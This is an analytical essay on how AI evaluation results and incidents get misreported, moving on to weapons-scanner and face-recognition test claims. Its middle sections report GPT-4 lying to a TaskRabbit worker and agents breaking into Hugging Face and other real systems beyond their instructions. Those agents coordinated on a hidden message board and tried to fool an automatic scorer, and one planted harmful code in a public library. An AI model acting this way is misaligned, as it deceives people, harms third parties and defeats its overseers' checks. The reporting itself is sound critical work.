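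Both scores are useful. The adapted set-up comes closer to showing what the model can do with suitable software around it, which matters to customers who plan to build such software. The standard set-up is better for comparing models because every developer's model gets the same treatment. In another November review, Mowshowitz gave the standard score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as 79%, almost nine percentage points above the standard score of OpenAI's model. Comparing that 79% with the 100% OpenAI's model scored in the adapted set-up would put OpenAI's model ahead instead, even though both numbers are correct.

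OpenAI had a similar problem earlier with o3, a reasoning model it announced in December 2024. It said o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had created with OpenAI's funding. No other model at the time had solved more than 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version OpenAI had released and found that it solved about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested several innocent explanations for the gap between its score and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have given the model more computing power or better supporting software, or tested it on a different selection of the problems. OpenAI had not concealed the weaker result, since its December chart included a lower score close to Epoch AI's later one, but its announcement had emphasised the higher score. The model that customers got in April was also a different version, which OpenAI had adjusted for speed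 and everyday use. It had the same name as the announced model but scored less than half as high.

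## How results from test scenarios are told as events

Evaluators also put models into staged situations and record what they do. These records read like news stories, while a benchmark score sounds like a test result. An evaluator might report that a model did something in three of ten runs of a particular set-up, and other people then write "the AI did it". That may be true, since it happened at least once, but readers have to guess who set the task, whether a person helped, whether anything real was at stake and how often the model did it.

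A warning that a model can do something can still be correct if the number of runs is left out, because one run is enough to prove it, but anyone who wants to know how often it happens will be misled. Leaving out human help is worse. If a researcher supplied one of the steps, the run doesn't prove that the model could have done the whole job alone. When the instructions are left out, a model that did as it was told appears to have acted on its own initiative. When the word "simulated" is left out, readers may think the victims were real.

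### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its system card included an example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. Boing Boing (2023) reprinted the steps. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved, which is a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The description ended: "The human then provides the results."

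The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later released *The TaskRabbit example*, a six-page record of the run, because the example had "received more attention than we anticipated". The record shows how much people contributed. Researchers told the model that it could not process images and that its task was to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a fake name (Mary Brown) and a debit card with $250 on it. ARC had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher clicked and typed for the model, following its written commands, and was "fairly forgiving" when these were unclear.

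The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker, who soon reported that the account was ready. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced that idea with new reasoning that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model asked the worker, who solved one puzzle, and the site produced a second. The worker asked about robots only after that.

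Nobody suggested the lie to the model. The worker accepted it and solved the second puzzle, but the model left a five-star review and a 10% tip before returning to the site, and by then the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher ended the run there. The last step in OpenAI's account was therefore accurate, though most readers would take it to mean that the model gained access to the site.

Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* gets the order of events wrong. The worker had taken the job and opened the account well before GPT-4 lied. The mistake is understandable, because Vice was working from OpenAI's short description and warned that some details were unclear. Vice also wrote that GPT-4 had deceived a human to get "what it wanted done", but the researchers had chosen the task. Although people remember the story for the lie, the main result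 of the evaluation was fairly reassuring. Vice reported near the end that ARC had found GPT-4 "ineffective" at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

Later versions were even less faithful to the test. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Lie on TaskRabbit*, the model pretends to be "a blind worker" on the site, although the model was the customer. The Spectator Australia wrote that the chatbot had used TaskRabbit "on its own (although under a former instruction)", which is close to a contradiction. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, files the test under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", although the goal was ARC's. Still, the model deceived a real person, so it isn't absurd to call the deception an incident.

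The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reconstructed the test from ARC's initial report, and her post led at least one sceptical reader to go back to the sources. The thinkingaides post *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* reports that a pop-up note on ARC's website contradicted the text of the page. It adds that the six-page record finally explained how a program that couldn't get past a CAPTCHA had paid anyone, by showing that ARC had given it the money. Another thinkingaides post, *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, quotes a later retelling that introduces the episode with "Maybe most frightening". The quoted passage has the hiring and the lie in the right order but doesn't indicate who set the task or paid for it.

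Sceptics can overcorrect, though. The lie deserved attention because the researchers did not tell the model to deny being a robot, although they supplied a false human name and the model's excuse resembles what they had told it about its inability to process images. ARC was deliberately looking for abilities "just beyond the reach of current models", and helped when the model got stuck on something that seemed trivial. A fair version short enough for a newspaper would be: "In a test where researchers set the task, paid for it and helped with one step, GPT-4 lied to a worker without any instruction to lie." This version gives no rate because ARC described a single run.

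### Mythos and the undefended network

By 2026 evaluators were publishing success counts and limits together. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for general release, and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested its hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

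The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Because the three full runs count as 32 steps each, the other seven must have averaged about 18, a little over halfway. With only ten attempts, the success rate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval (Wilson) runs from about 11% to 60%.

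The institute had told Mythos to attack and given it access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it network access. The institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

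Some limits of the tests may have made Mythos look weaker than it was. Its performance was still rising at the cap of 100 million tokens, as in the institute's earlier tests. It also failed a second simulation, which focused on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers, so the failure is poor evidence that factories are safe.

Writers drew opposite messages from this page. In Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the quotation marks suggest that the institute used the word "unprecedented". The institute's post never does, though it calls Mythos a "step up" and describes "significant improvement". Quinn, on the technology site Digit, reported that the model "struggles more with complex, real-world attack chains". The institute had tested no real-world attack chains, and Mythos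 did better on the simulated one than any earlier model. Quinn did mention the uncertainty over well-defended systems, as did The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, which also gave the 3 out of 10 result. The Decoder's headline omits "small" and the condition that the attacker already has access, but it keeps "weakly defended", which matters most to a company wondering whether it is at risk.

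An accurate score can also mislead if it comes from the wrong part of the test. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* cites Mythos's score of more than 85% on "Apprentice" tasks and finds the picture more nuanced than the hype. Apprentice tasks are among the easier ones, so the score is weak evidence of what is new in Mythos.

Others used the evaluation to give advice. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) wrote that it "backs up Anthropic's claims" about finding vulnerabilities. He also relayed Drew Breunig's argument that, since results kept improving as the institute used more tokens, defenders must spend more on finding weaknesses than attackers spend on exploiting them. This hypothesis is sensible, but the institute built its networks to be breakable. On a well-maintained real network, extra spending might stop turning up new weaknesses.

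The law firm Stephenson Harwood told clients that the institute had run "the same cyber-skill tests" since 2023 and could compare models directly. The institute says it has built progressively harder tests since then, and its chart for the two hardest levels starts with models from August 2025. *Mythos or mirage* (Jowers, 2026), published by Airbus's security business, presents the evaluation as a first glimpse of the real situation but warns security teams against the marketing. Jowers isn't neutral either, because a security consultancy can sell services to both worried and disappointed clients.

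In May the institute tested a newer version. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the model had beaten every simulation the institute had, of which there were two. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes success counts of 6 out of 10 on the company network and 3 out of 10 on the industrial one. No model had finished the industrial simulation before. The rise from 3 to 6 on the company network could easily be luck.

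### When the test reached a real company

The institute had left open whether a model could break into a properly defended system. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had done this during ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking ability. It cited the institute's evaluations and wrote that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". That inference is fair, but the attack took hundreds of cooperating agents several days, so it doesn't show how one agent would do.

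The word "test" understates this incident. OpenAI described a "security incident during model evaluation" in which the models went to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". Both phrases are accurate about why the agents were running, but the agents reached computers belonging to another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) that they had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and collected credentials for its live systems.

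On the same day, METR published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. Anthropic could do the same in METR's later assessment.

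According to the report, agents went beyond OpenAI's instructions, which allowed them to use only one specified weakness in their assigned target. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, and joined the attack anyway. OpenAI's July statement could give the simpler impression that the agents only did what they had been told to do, because it said the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation".

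Wijk and colleagues trace the attack to attempts to pass the test, whereas the other version is that the agents had turned against their makers and were pursuing their own plans. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken in the required way, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a group that none of its models had ever solved. The agents were stuck on flawed tasks, and nothing in their training reliably made them give up.

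The two reports emphasize different motives. OpenAI had said in July that the models were looking for test solutions, and in August it still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver". Wijk and colleagues think the main aim of the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents had already worked out the expected answers by a forbidden route and wanted it to look as if they had reached them legitimately. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, adds that some agents did want solutions to particular tasks.

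The phrase "they stole the answers" suggests a student with a crib sheet. The agents also tried to fool their examiner, which would be worse in a student, but the examiner was a program, and the investigators found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The attempt made no difference, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

OpenAI's July statement was least informative about the company's own supervision. It said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the August timeline, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI's alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected the alert to the breach a day later. It also acknowledged that an internal team had seen signs of the message board and of forbidden internet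 access in late May, but that the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not learn how significant these signs were. The July sentence was true, but a reader would think that OpenAI had caught its models while the breach was under way.

METR's report cannot establish how careless OpenAI was, because OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and the agreement excluded the quality of its safeguards and its response. The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They found no case of the model lying to them, but said they might not have noticed. Their counts of messages and agents are probably close to correct, but their account of what the agents were trying to do should be read with more caution.

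Press accounts differed in which details they kept. On the first day, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that such attacks were more likely when developers removed the usual safeguards, an important condition of the test. Six weeks later, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that "thousands of AI agents" had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the message board. The message count matches METR's, but METR attributed those messages to about 1,200 agents. The larger number may have come from the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in total.

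### Anthropic's two accounts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the test environment. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that withdrew much of the first explanation.

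| Point | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three | Four, the earliest from January |
| Kind of failure | "Closer to a harness and operational failure" than one of alignment | Misaligned behaviour: biased reasoning and recklessness |
| What the models believed | That the real systems were part of the exercise | The company should not have relied on what the models wrote about this |
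| The newest model, which stopped its attack | The behaviour Anthropic most wanted to see | Possibly a "lucky outcome", because it carried on in most reruns |
| Opus 4.7's attack | Extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows | Also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |

Companies as well as journalists can treat a model's behavior in one test run as evidence of its general character. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the newest model's decision to stop as a reason for "cautious optimism", though it warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The decision came from a single run, and when Anthropic restarted the model from points within that run, it usually went on with the attack.

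The same method undermined the claim about belief. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 placed harmful code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model kept writing that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic edited the record to make a simulation less plausible and reran the model from that point. The model then acknowledged more often that it might cause real harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK institute, which had given it internet access on purpose, so a faulty connection can't explain those actions.

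Readers had reason for doubt before September. The July post said that Opus 4.7 had recognised a real system and continued, and Forkast used Anthropic's own data to argue that the operational explanation was incomplete. According to TechSpot, Anthropic spoke of a "failure of operational security" while accepting that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

Two news accounts of the July post show how hard it is to describe such a case neutrally. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction saying that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their test environment. The correction was right, since the environment was open, but it also brought the story closer to Anthropic's preferred explanation, which the company later abandoned. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* says that Claude "had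 a misunderstanding with the prompt", which attributes to the model a mistake that Anthropic's post had described as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor.

The July figures can also mislead readers about risk. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. Quoting that ratio as the risk assumes that the models had a real chance to do harm in every run. Anthropic selected runs in which a model could have reached the internet, but it didn't report in the July post how many actually had a working connection.

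A number in the September assessment could cause the opposite mistake. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. It would be badly wrong to report this as "Claude attacks real companies in 80% of cases", because Anthropic designed the scenario to provoke the behaviour, without the safeguards that customers' versions have. When the newer models wrote that their surroundings were simulated, they were correct, which makes their 30% difficult to interpret even for Anthropic.

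### Whether alarm is advertising

Some critics think this kind of disclosure promotes the product. In *「超知能」近づく？*, the Japanese translation of a September 2026 MIT Technology Review article, Gebru and Bender argue that the summer's hacking incidents were fundamentally security failures. They say talk of "rogue models" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They also say companies choose humanlike language to make software seem powerful and close to general intelligence, and that much of the press repeated that language.

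Critics had made similar points within days of OpenAI's first statement. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel says that calling a model "rogue" lets a company blame the model instead of its own experiment. The security expert Marcus Hutchins says that if he had committed a criminal hack, lawyers, not marketers, would have written his press release. Heather Ceylan, head of security at the software company Box, finds the spin "a little too clean" because OpenAI got to display a frightening capability and also appear responsible.

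Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributes the claim that the model went "rogue" to OpenAI, but the word does not appear in OpenAI's post of 21 July, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI described the event. At least some of the science fiction language came from the press. A Fortune writer (2026) who printed out Hugging Face's report to read on the train called it "my strange, stapled sci-fi novel".

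The critics have a stronger argument about the grammar of OpenAI's post. In most sentences about the attack, the models are the subject, and they identify, chain and infer. OpenAI becomes the subject in the sentences about discovery, investigation and repair. The post also calls the capabilities "state-of-the-art" and ends by encouraging security teams to apply for access to the models. It presents the models' ability to break into a real company as both an admission and a selling point.

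Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, offer an economic explanation for overselling in general. High benchmark scores bring AI companies prestige, trust and customers, and the people who profit most from calling a system humanlike also claim to understand it best. Branford and Kraft therefore think it "plausible and necessary" to assume an economic or political motive. One of their examples is Llama 4. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that its results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

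Their argument is about scores, and applying it to a break-in takes an extra step, because a break-in can bring lawsuits and regulation as well as admiration. The argument is also about motive, and a company may profit from a frightening claim even if it is true. Security companies such as Rapid7 and Sophos have a motive too. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) compared the incident to a "warning shot" within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI adopted the phrase in August. Sophos drew lessons for its readers from the Anthropic cases.

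Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose writer discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, calls the idea of a marketing stunt "ridiculous", arguing that OpenAI lost control of its models, they hacked a partner, and the company failed to notice for days. The column concedes that OpenAI might gain by presenting a security failure as proof of capability, but doubts that the gain would outweigh the damage. It also argues that people can both blame the company and worry about the model, because developers are responsible for what their models do but don't fully control them.

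The best evidence against the stunt theory is Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July, made before OpenAI had been linked to the attack. Hugging Face did not yet know who had attacked it and had no AI company's framing to copy, but it said the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and matched a scenario the industry had been predicting. METR's later findings depended on OpenAI's cooperation, but they are detailed enough to rule out a simple lapse in security, because they show that agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and then took part.

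Gebru and Bender are right that security failed in both companies' cases, and that "the model did it" is a poor excuse. But Anthropic's July post doesn't fit well with the theory that companies play up their models' autonomy for publicity. The post blamed a misconfigured environment and said the models had arguably behaved reasonably. That explanation also served Anthropic's interests, since customers would rather have a connection that can be fixed than a reckless model. It is close to the critics' own view that the real problem was poor security. Anthropic had abandoned that explanation about two weeks before their article appeared.

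## How vendors advertise independent test results: weapons scanners and face recognition

AI vendors also advertise outside test results, but customers can seldom compare the advertisement with the full report. Evolv's weapons scanners and several companies' face recognition software are exceptions, because reporters obtained a private test report on the scanners and the US standards institute, NIST, published detailed face recognition results. Both tests are several years old, so the scores are a poor guide to today's products, but the documents show what sellers and critics left out.

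### Two versions of one test report

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells a walk-through scanner called Express to stadiums, schools and hospitals. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and material of objects people carry, and Evolv says its AI can tell weapons from keys and phones. In BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, Evolv's chief executive says the company has digital signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives".

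In October 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Express at the gates of a soccer match in Columbus, Ohio. Three security professionals rated it from 0 to 3 on 41 criteria. In March 2022 NCS4 published a 25-page report that gave Express an overall score of 2.84. Evolv also showed customers a 52-page version under a confidentiality agreement. The research firm IPVM received that version by mistake through a records request and made it public in autumn 2022, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*.

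| Subject | Private version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Large knives | 1.3 out of 3 | No separate score |
| Very small pistols | 92% detected, below the required standard | No separate result |
| All eight tests of metal detection | Eight scores | One average, 2.7 |
| Evaluators' advice to be fully open with customers about the results | Included | Left out |

The BBC reported that Express missed large knives 42% of the time in 24 walkthroughs, which means 10 misses. NBC Chicago gives the same result as a 58% detection rate. IPVM, working from the same document, puts the rate at 53% and adds that Express never detected some of the knives. No whole number of detections out of 24 comes to 53%, so IPVM must have counted or averaged differently. The discrepancy matters little in such a small test, since the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) for 14 detections in 24 attempts runs from 39%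 to 76%.

Averaging hid the knife result. If the eight metal-detection tests counted equally, the seven without knives must have averaged 2.9. The 41 points in the overall score also included whether a tablet showed a red icon when it lost its connection, for which Express received full marks. If all 41 counted equally, a zero for knives would have lowered the overall score only from 2.84 to 2.81.

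### Evolv's part in the test

IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* draws on more than 1,000 pages of documents, including a draft contract that names Evolv as the test's "sponsor". Two people familiar with the costs estimated the fee at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, listed at $10,000 each. Evolv drafted the scoring criteria from an NCS4 template, and an NCS4 director encouraged the company to add features it liked to show off in demonstrations.

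After seeing the first draft of the report, an Evolv executive complained that the results "appear lower than expected". At least 13 more drafts followed. The BBC saw one in which an Evolv employee had deleted the knife score and the conclusion that knives "were not consistently detected". Evolv also changed a warning that umbrellas and other harmless objects "will produce false alerts" to "may produce". NCS4 had not tested large harmless items, so "may" was arguably the better word, but laptops were already setting off false alarms in schools.

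NCS4 said it used tracked changes only to collect feedback, kept control of the document and never edited an individual rating. Evolv said it had never asked for a score to be changed. But IPVM found an email in which Evolv's marketing chief asked, the day before publication, whether NCS4 could delete a low score for the audible alarm. NCS4 refused, but it withdrew a rating for another feature, saying the evaluators had not observed that feature properly. Evolv had earlier insisted that it "fully met" the requirement.

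IPVM's reporting is adversarial, and its charge that NCS4 let Evolv "rig" the test goes beyond what the emails show. But the public report is open to criticism even if nobody altered a score, because Evolv published the average and kept the bad scores in the private version.

Evolv then advertised the result as "third party validation" from a "trusted, fully independent third party". NCS4 would not count as independent by Adan and colleagues' definition, because Evolv had drafted the scoring criteria and influenced what was published. NCS4 itself rejected the word "validation", telling IPVM that its exercises lacked the necessary controls and that its white papers were reports "of observation". In its post, Evolv did explain that the score meant Express had met the criteria "on average" and that the company shared sensitive details only in private, so an attentive buyer would have known to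 ask for them.

Evolv defended the secrecy by arguing that publishing the scanner's weaknesses would give attackers a blueprint. The BBC evidently saw some sense in this, since it did not name the types of knife that got through. But Evolv could have published a single detection rate for all the knives combined. That would have greatly helped a school deciding whether to give up its metal detectors, without helping attackers much.

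### How each side described the settlement

In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had passed through an Evolv scanner. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), school officials then increased the scanner's sensitivity, which led to "a 50% false alarm rate". That could mean either that half of the alarms were false or that half of visitors set off the scanner.

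The FTC announced a complaint against Evolv and a settlement on 26 November 2024. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the complaint's two counts. One accused Evolv of making false and unsupported claims about how well Express worked. The other alleged that Evolv had advertised the NCS4 report as independent without disclosing that it had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information and sponsored luncheons at NCS4 conferences. Nobody disputed the overall score of 2.84 that Evolv quoted from the report.

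A federal court approved the settlement on 5 December. The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) allows Evolv to make claims about "testing, or the results of any testing" only if the claims are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It paid no penalty, but had to let some of its school customers cancel their contracts.

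The settlement was then simplified, as the test report had been. NBC Chicago's headline describes the FTC as "finding" that Evolv made false claims, but the FTC only alleged this, and the case ended before any court could decide whether it was true. NBC also lists subjects on which Evolv "cannot make statements", although the order allows any statement that Evolv can support.

Evolv, by contrast, understated the FTC's case. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), Evolv's interim chief executive says the inquiry was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC did not challenge the technology's "fundamental effectiveness". But the FTC had alleged that the Express scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. That seems to challenge its effectiveness, even though the complaint was about advertising and Evolv could go on selling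 the scanner. The digital rights group EFF quotes another passage of the complaint, in which the FTC calls the difference between Evolv's "weapons detection" and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction" because Express detects only metal.

By Evolv's count, the schools that the order allowed to cancel had only 237 of its 5,323 scanners. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports that many customers love the product and that it seems to have saved lives. Their satisfaction is some evidence that the scanners are convenient, but it doesn't show how many knives the scanners miss, which schools have no way to count. *Stand By Me*, by the anti-surveillance group S.T.O.P., describes fieldwork with IPVM at New York venues, where Evolv scanners flagged one visitor in four and none of those flagged had a weapon. That fieldwork measured false alarms, so it doesn't show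 how many knives the scanners miss either.

### Tested, validated, approved

Vendors say "tested by" whether an outside body wrote the test method, ran the test, checked that somebody else ran it properly or judged that the result was good enough. Only the last of these means that the product passed.

In February 2024, Evolv announced that the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) was among the testers that had found its Express weapons scanner "highly effective" at detecting firearms and many other weapons. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* recounts how the BBC discovered that the NPSA doesn't do this kind of testing. Evolv then changed its wording and said an independent company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the scanner to NPSA standards. Metrix NDT confirmed that it had run tests, but said it was "not correct to say we 'validated'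 the system", because judging the results was outside its remit.

The headline of *UK security firm Thruvision's threat detection system tested by NPSA* (2025) credits the NPSA with testing a rival scanner, but the article says that the scanner was tested according to the NPSA's method, and that the NPSA confirmed that Thruvision had followed the method and presented the results accurately. That check is valuable, and more than Evolv could point to, but it doesn't make the NPSA the tester. Nor does it show that the scanner performed well, since a company could present a poor result accurately.

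NIST runs its own face recognition tests, but anyone can enter, so advertising software as "NIST-tested" shows only that the company submitted it. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST's report on differences between demographic groups, states that naming a product implies no recommendation or endorsement. A vendor could truthfully quote its error rates or rank, but could not claim to have passed the report's comparison between groups, because there was no pass mark. The report notes that nobody had ever formally specified how large a difference would be tolerable in any use of biometrics.

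A vendor's decision not to submit its product for testing proves equally little. Privacy SOS, a site critical of surveillance, emphasized that Amazon had not submitted its Rekognition software to NIST. This left buyers without NIST figures, which is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't mean the software failed NIST's test.

### Two ways to be wrong about a face

Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software treats any pair that reaches it as the same person. A false negative occurs when two photographs of the same person score below the threshold, and a false positive occurs when photographs of two different people reach it.

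Suppose an office door compares each visitor's face with the photograph on a staff card, and the company tests it on two groups of people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees refused with their own card (false negatives) | 5 in 1,000 (0.5%) | 10 in 1,000 (1%) |
| People admitted with a colleague's card (false positives) | 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | 100 in 10,000 (1%) |

The manufacturer can correctly say that the door stops at least 99% of impostors in every group, and a critic can correctly say that it is 100 times as likely to admit an impostor from group B. Someone who looks only at false negatives will report that the groups differ by a factor of two and miss the larger problem. The company could raise the threshold to keep out more impostors, but it would then lock out more of its own staff.

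The invented figures resemble what NIST found. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by less than a factor of 3.

With good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China, however, had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. In American mugshots, the highest rates were for American Indians. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men in one-to-one comparisons, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

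False negatives followed a different pattern. Black people had the lowest rates in the mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates in the lower-quality border photographs. Calling face recognition "less accurate" for a group is therefore unclear without specifying the type of error and the photographs used.

An important exception was some developers' highly accurate algorithms for searching a database (one-to-many identification), in which differences in false positives between groups were "undetectable". Grother and colleagues named six developers of such algorithms, including Idemia and NEC. They also expected more accurate algorithms in general to have smaller differences between groups, because such algorithms make fewer errors overall.

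### How the industry quoted the report

The industry promoted this exception as a main finding. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (Parker, 2020), written for the Security Industry Association, lists as a key takeaway that the most accurate technologies showed "undetectable" differences between demographic groups. NIST had used the word only for false positives in certain database searches. The paper includes those limits later, but the takeaway box omits them. The think tank ITIF kept the qualifier "the best" in the title of its 2020 analysis, *The Critics Were Wrong*, which goes on to call the best algorithms "Neither Racist Nor Sexist". That claim covers only a few products, but the title's first half dismisses critics who had been talking about the whole field.

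Parker has a good argument that the best results are evidence against bias being inherent in the technology. If six developers could remove a measurable gap, large gaps aren't inevitable. He is also right that the most extreme ratios should be interpreted carefully. One of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people from Somalia but 0.07% for people from neighbouring Ethiopia, which may reflect faulty data or different photographic conditions. NIST did not try to explain the differences it measured.

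His preference for absolute rates over ratios is less convincing. He quotes one algorithm's false match rates of 0.1% for Black women, 0.025% for Black men and 0.01% for white men, and points out that all three are tiny. They are tiny for a single comparison, but the chance of a false match can grow with the number of comparisons. He gives a flight with 250 passengers as an example of a small database that naturally limits false positives. If the software compared a stranger with each passenger in turn, and the rate held for every comparison, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − (1 − 0.001)^250, or 22%, at the rate for Black women and 2.5% at the rate for white men. Some database-search algorithms avoid this build-up, so buyers need to know which kind they are getting.

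The chief executive of the face recognition company Blink Identity went further, telling Biometric Update that the difference in false positive rates between Black women and white men was only ".002 percent". The gap in Parker's example is 0.09 percentage points, 45 times as large, so the smaller figure can't be true of face recognition in general. It also leaves out the ratio between the two rates, which could be large. For example, a rate of 0.0021% is only 0.002 percentage points above a rate of 0.0001%, but it is 21 times as high.

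Parker explains that NIST drew its charts on a logarithmic scale because readers "don't perceive differences in numbers near 100% well". A year later, his association, the Security Industry Association, used such numbers in a paper of its own. *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021) says that many leading technologies are over 99.7% accurate overall, and that the top 100 algorithms are over 97.25% accurate even for the worst-performing group. These limits correspond to error rates of 0.3% and 2.75%, a ninefold difference. "Accuracy" also doesn't specify whether the errors are false positives or false negatives, an omission that Grother and colleagues had specifically complained about.

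Parker quotes NIST's statement that differences in false positives are "immaterial" in police investigations where the software always returns a fixed number of candidates for a person to review. In the same passage, Grother and colleagues write that what matters then is the human response, and cite evidence that people's ability to judge the candidates is poor and varied. This was Parker's most consequential omission, and he presented human review as a safeguard. He added that US police had used the technology for over a decade without any example of it contributing to a mistaken arrest. In January 2020, a month before the paper's date, Detroit police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a face recognition search, though the case did not become public until that June.

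According to Biometric Update, another trade body, the International Biometrics + Identity Association, conceded that the worst algorithms showed significant differences between groups but said nobody would use those algorithms. NIST, however, had found differences in a majority of the algorithms it tested, not only the worst.

### How critics quoted it

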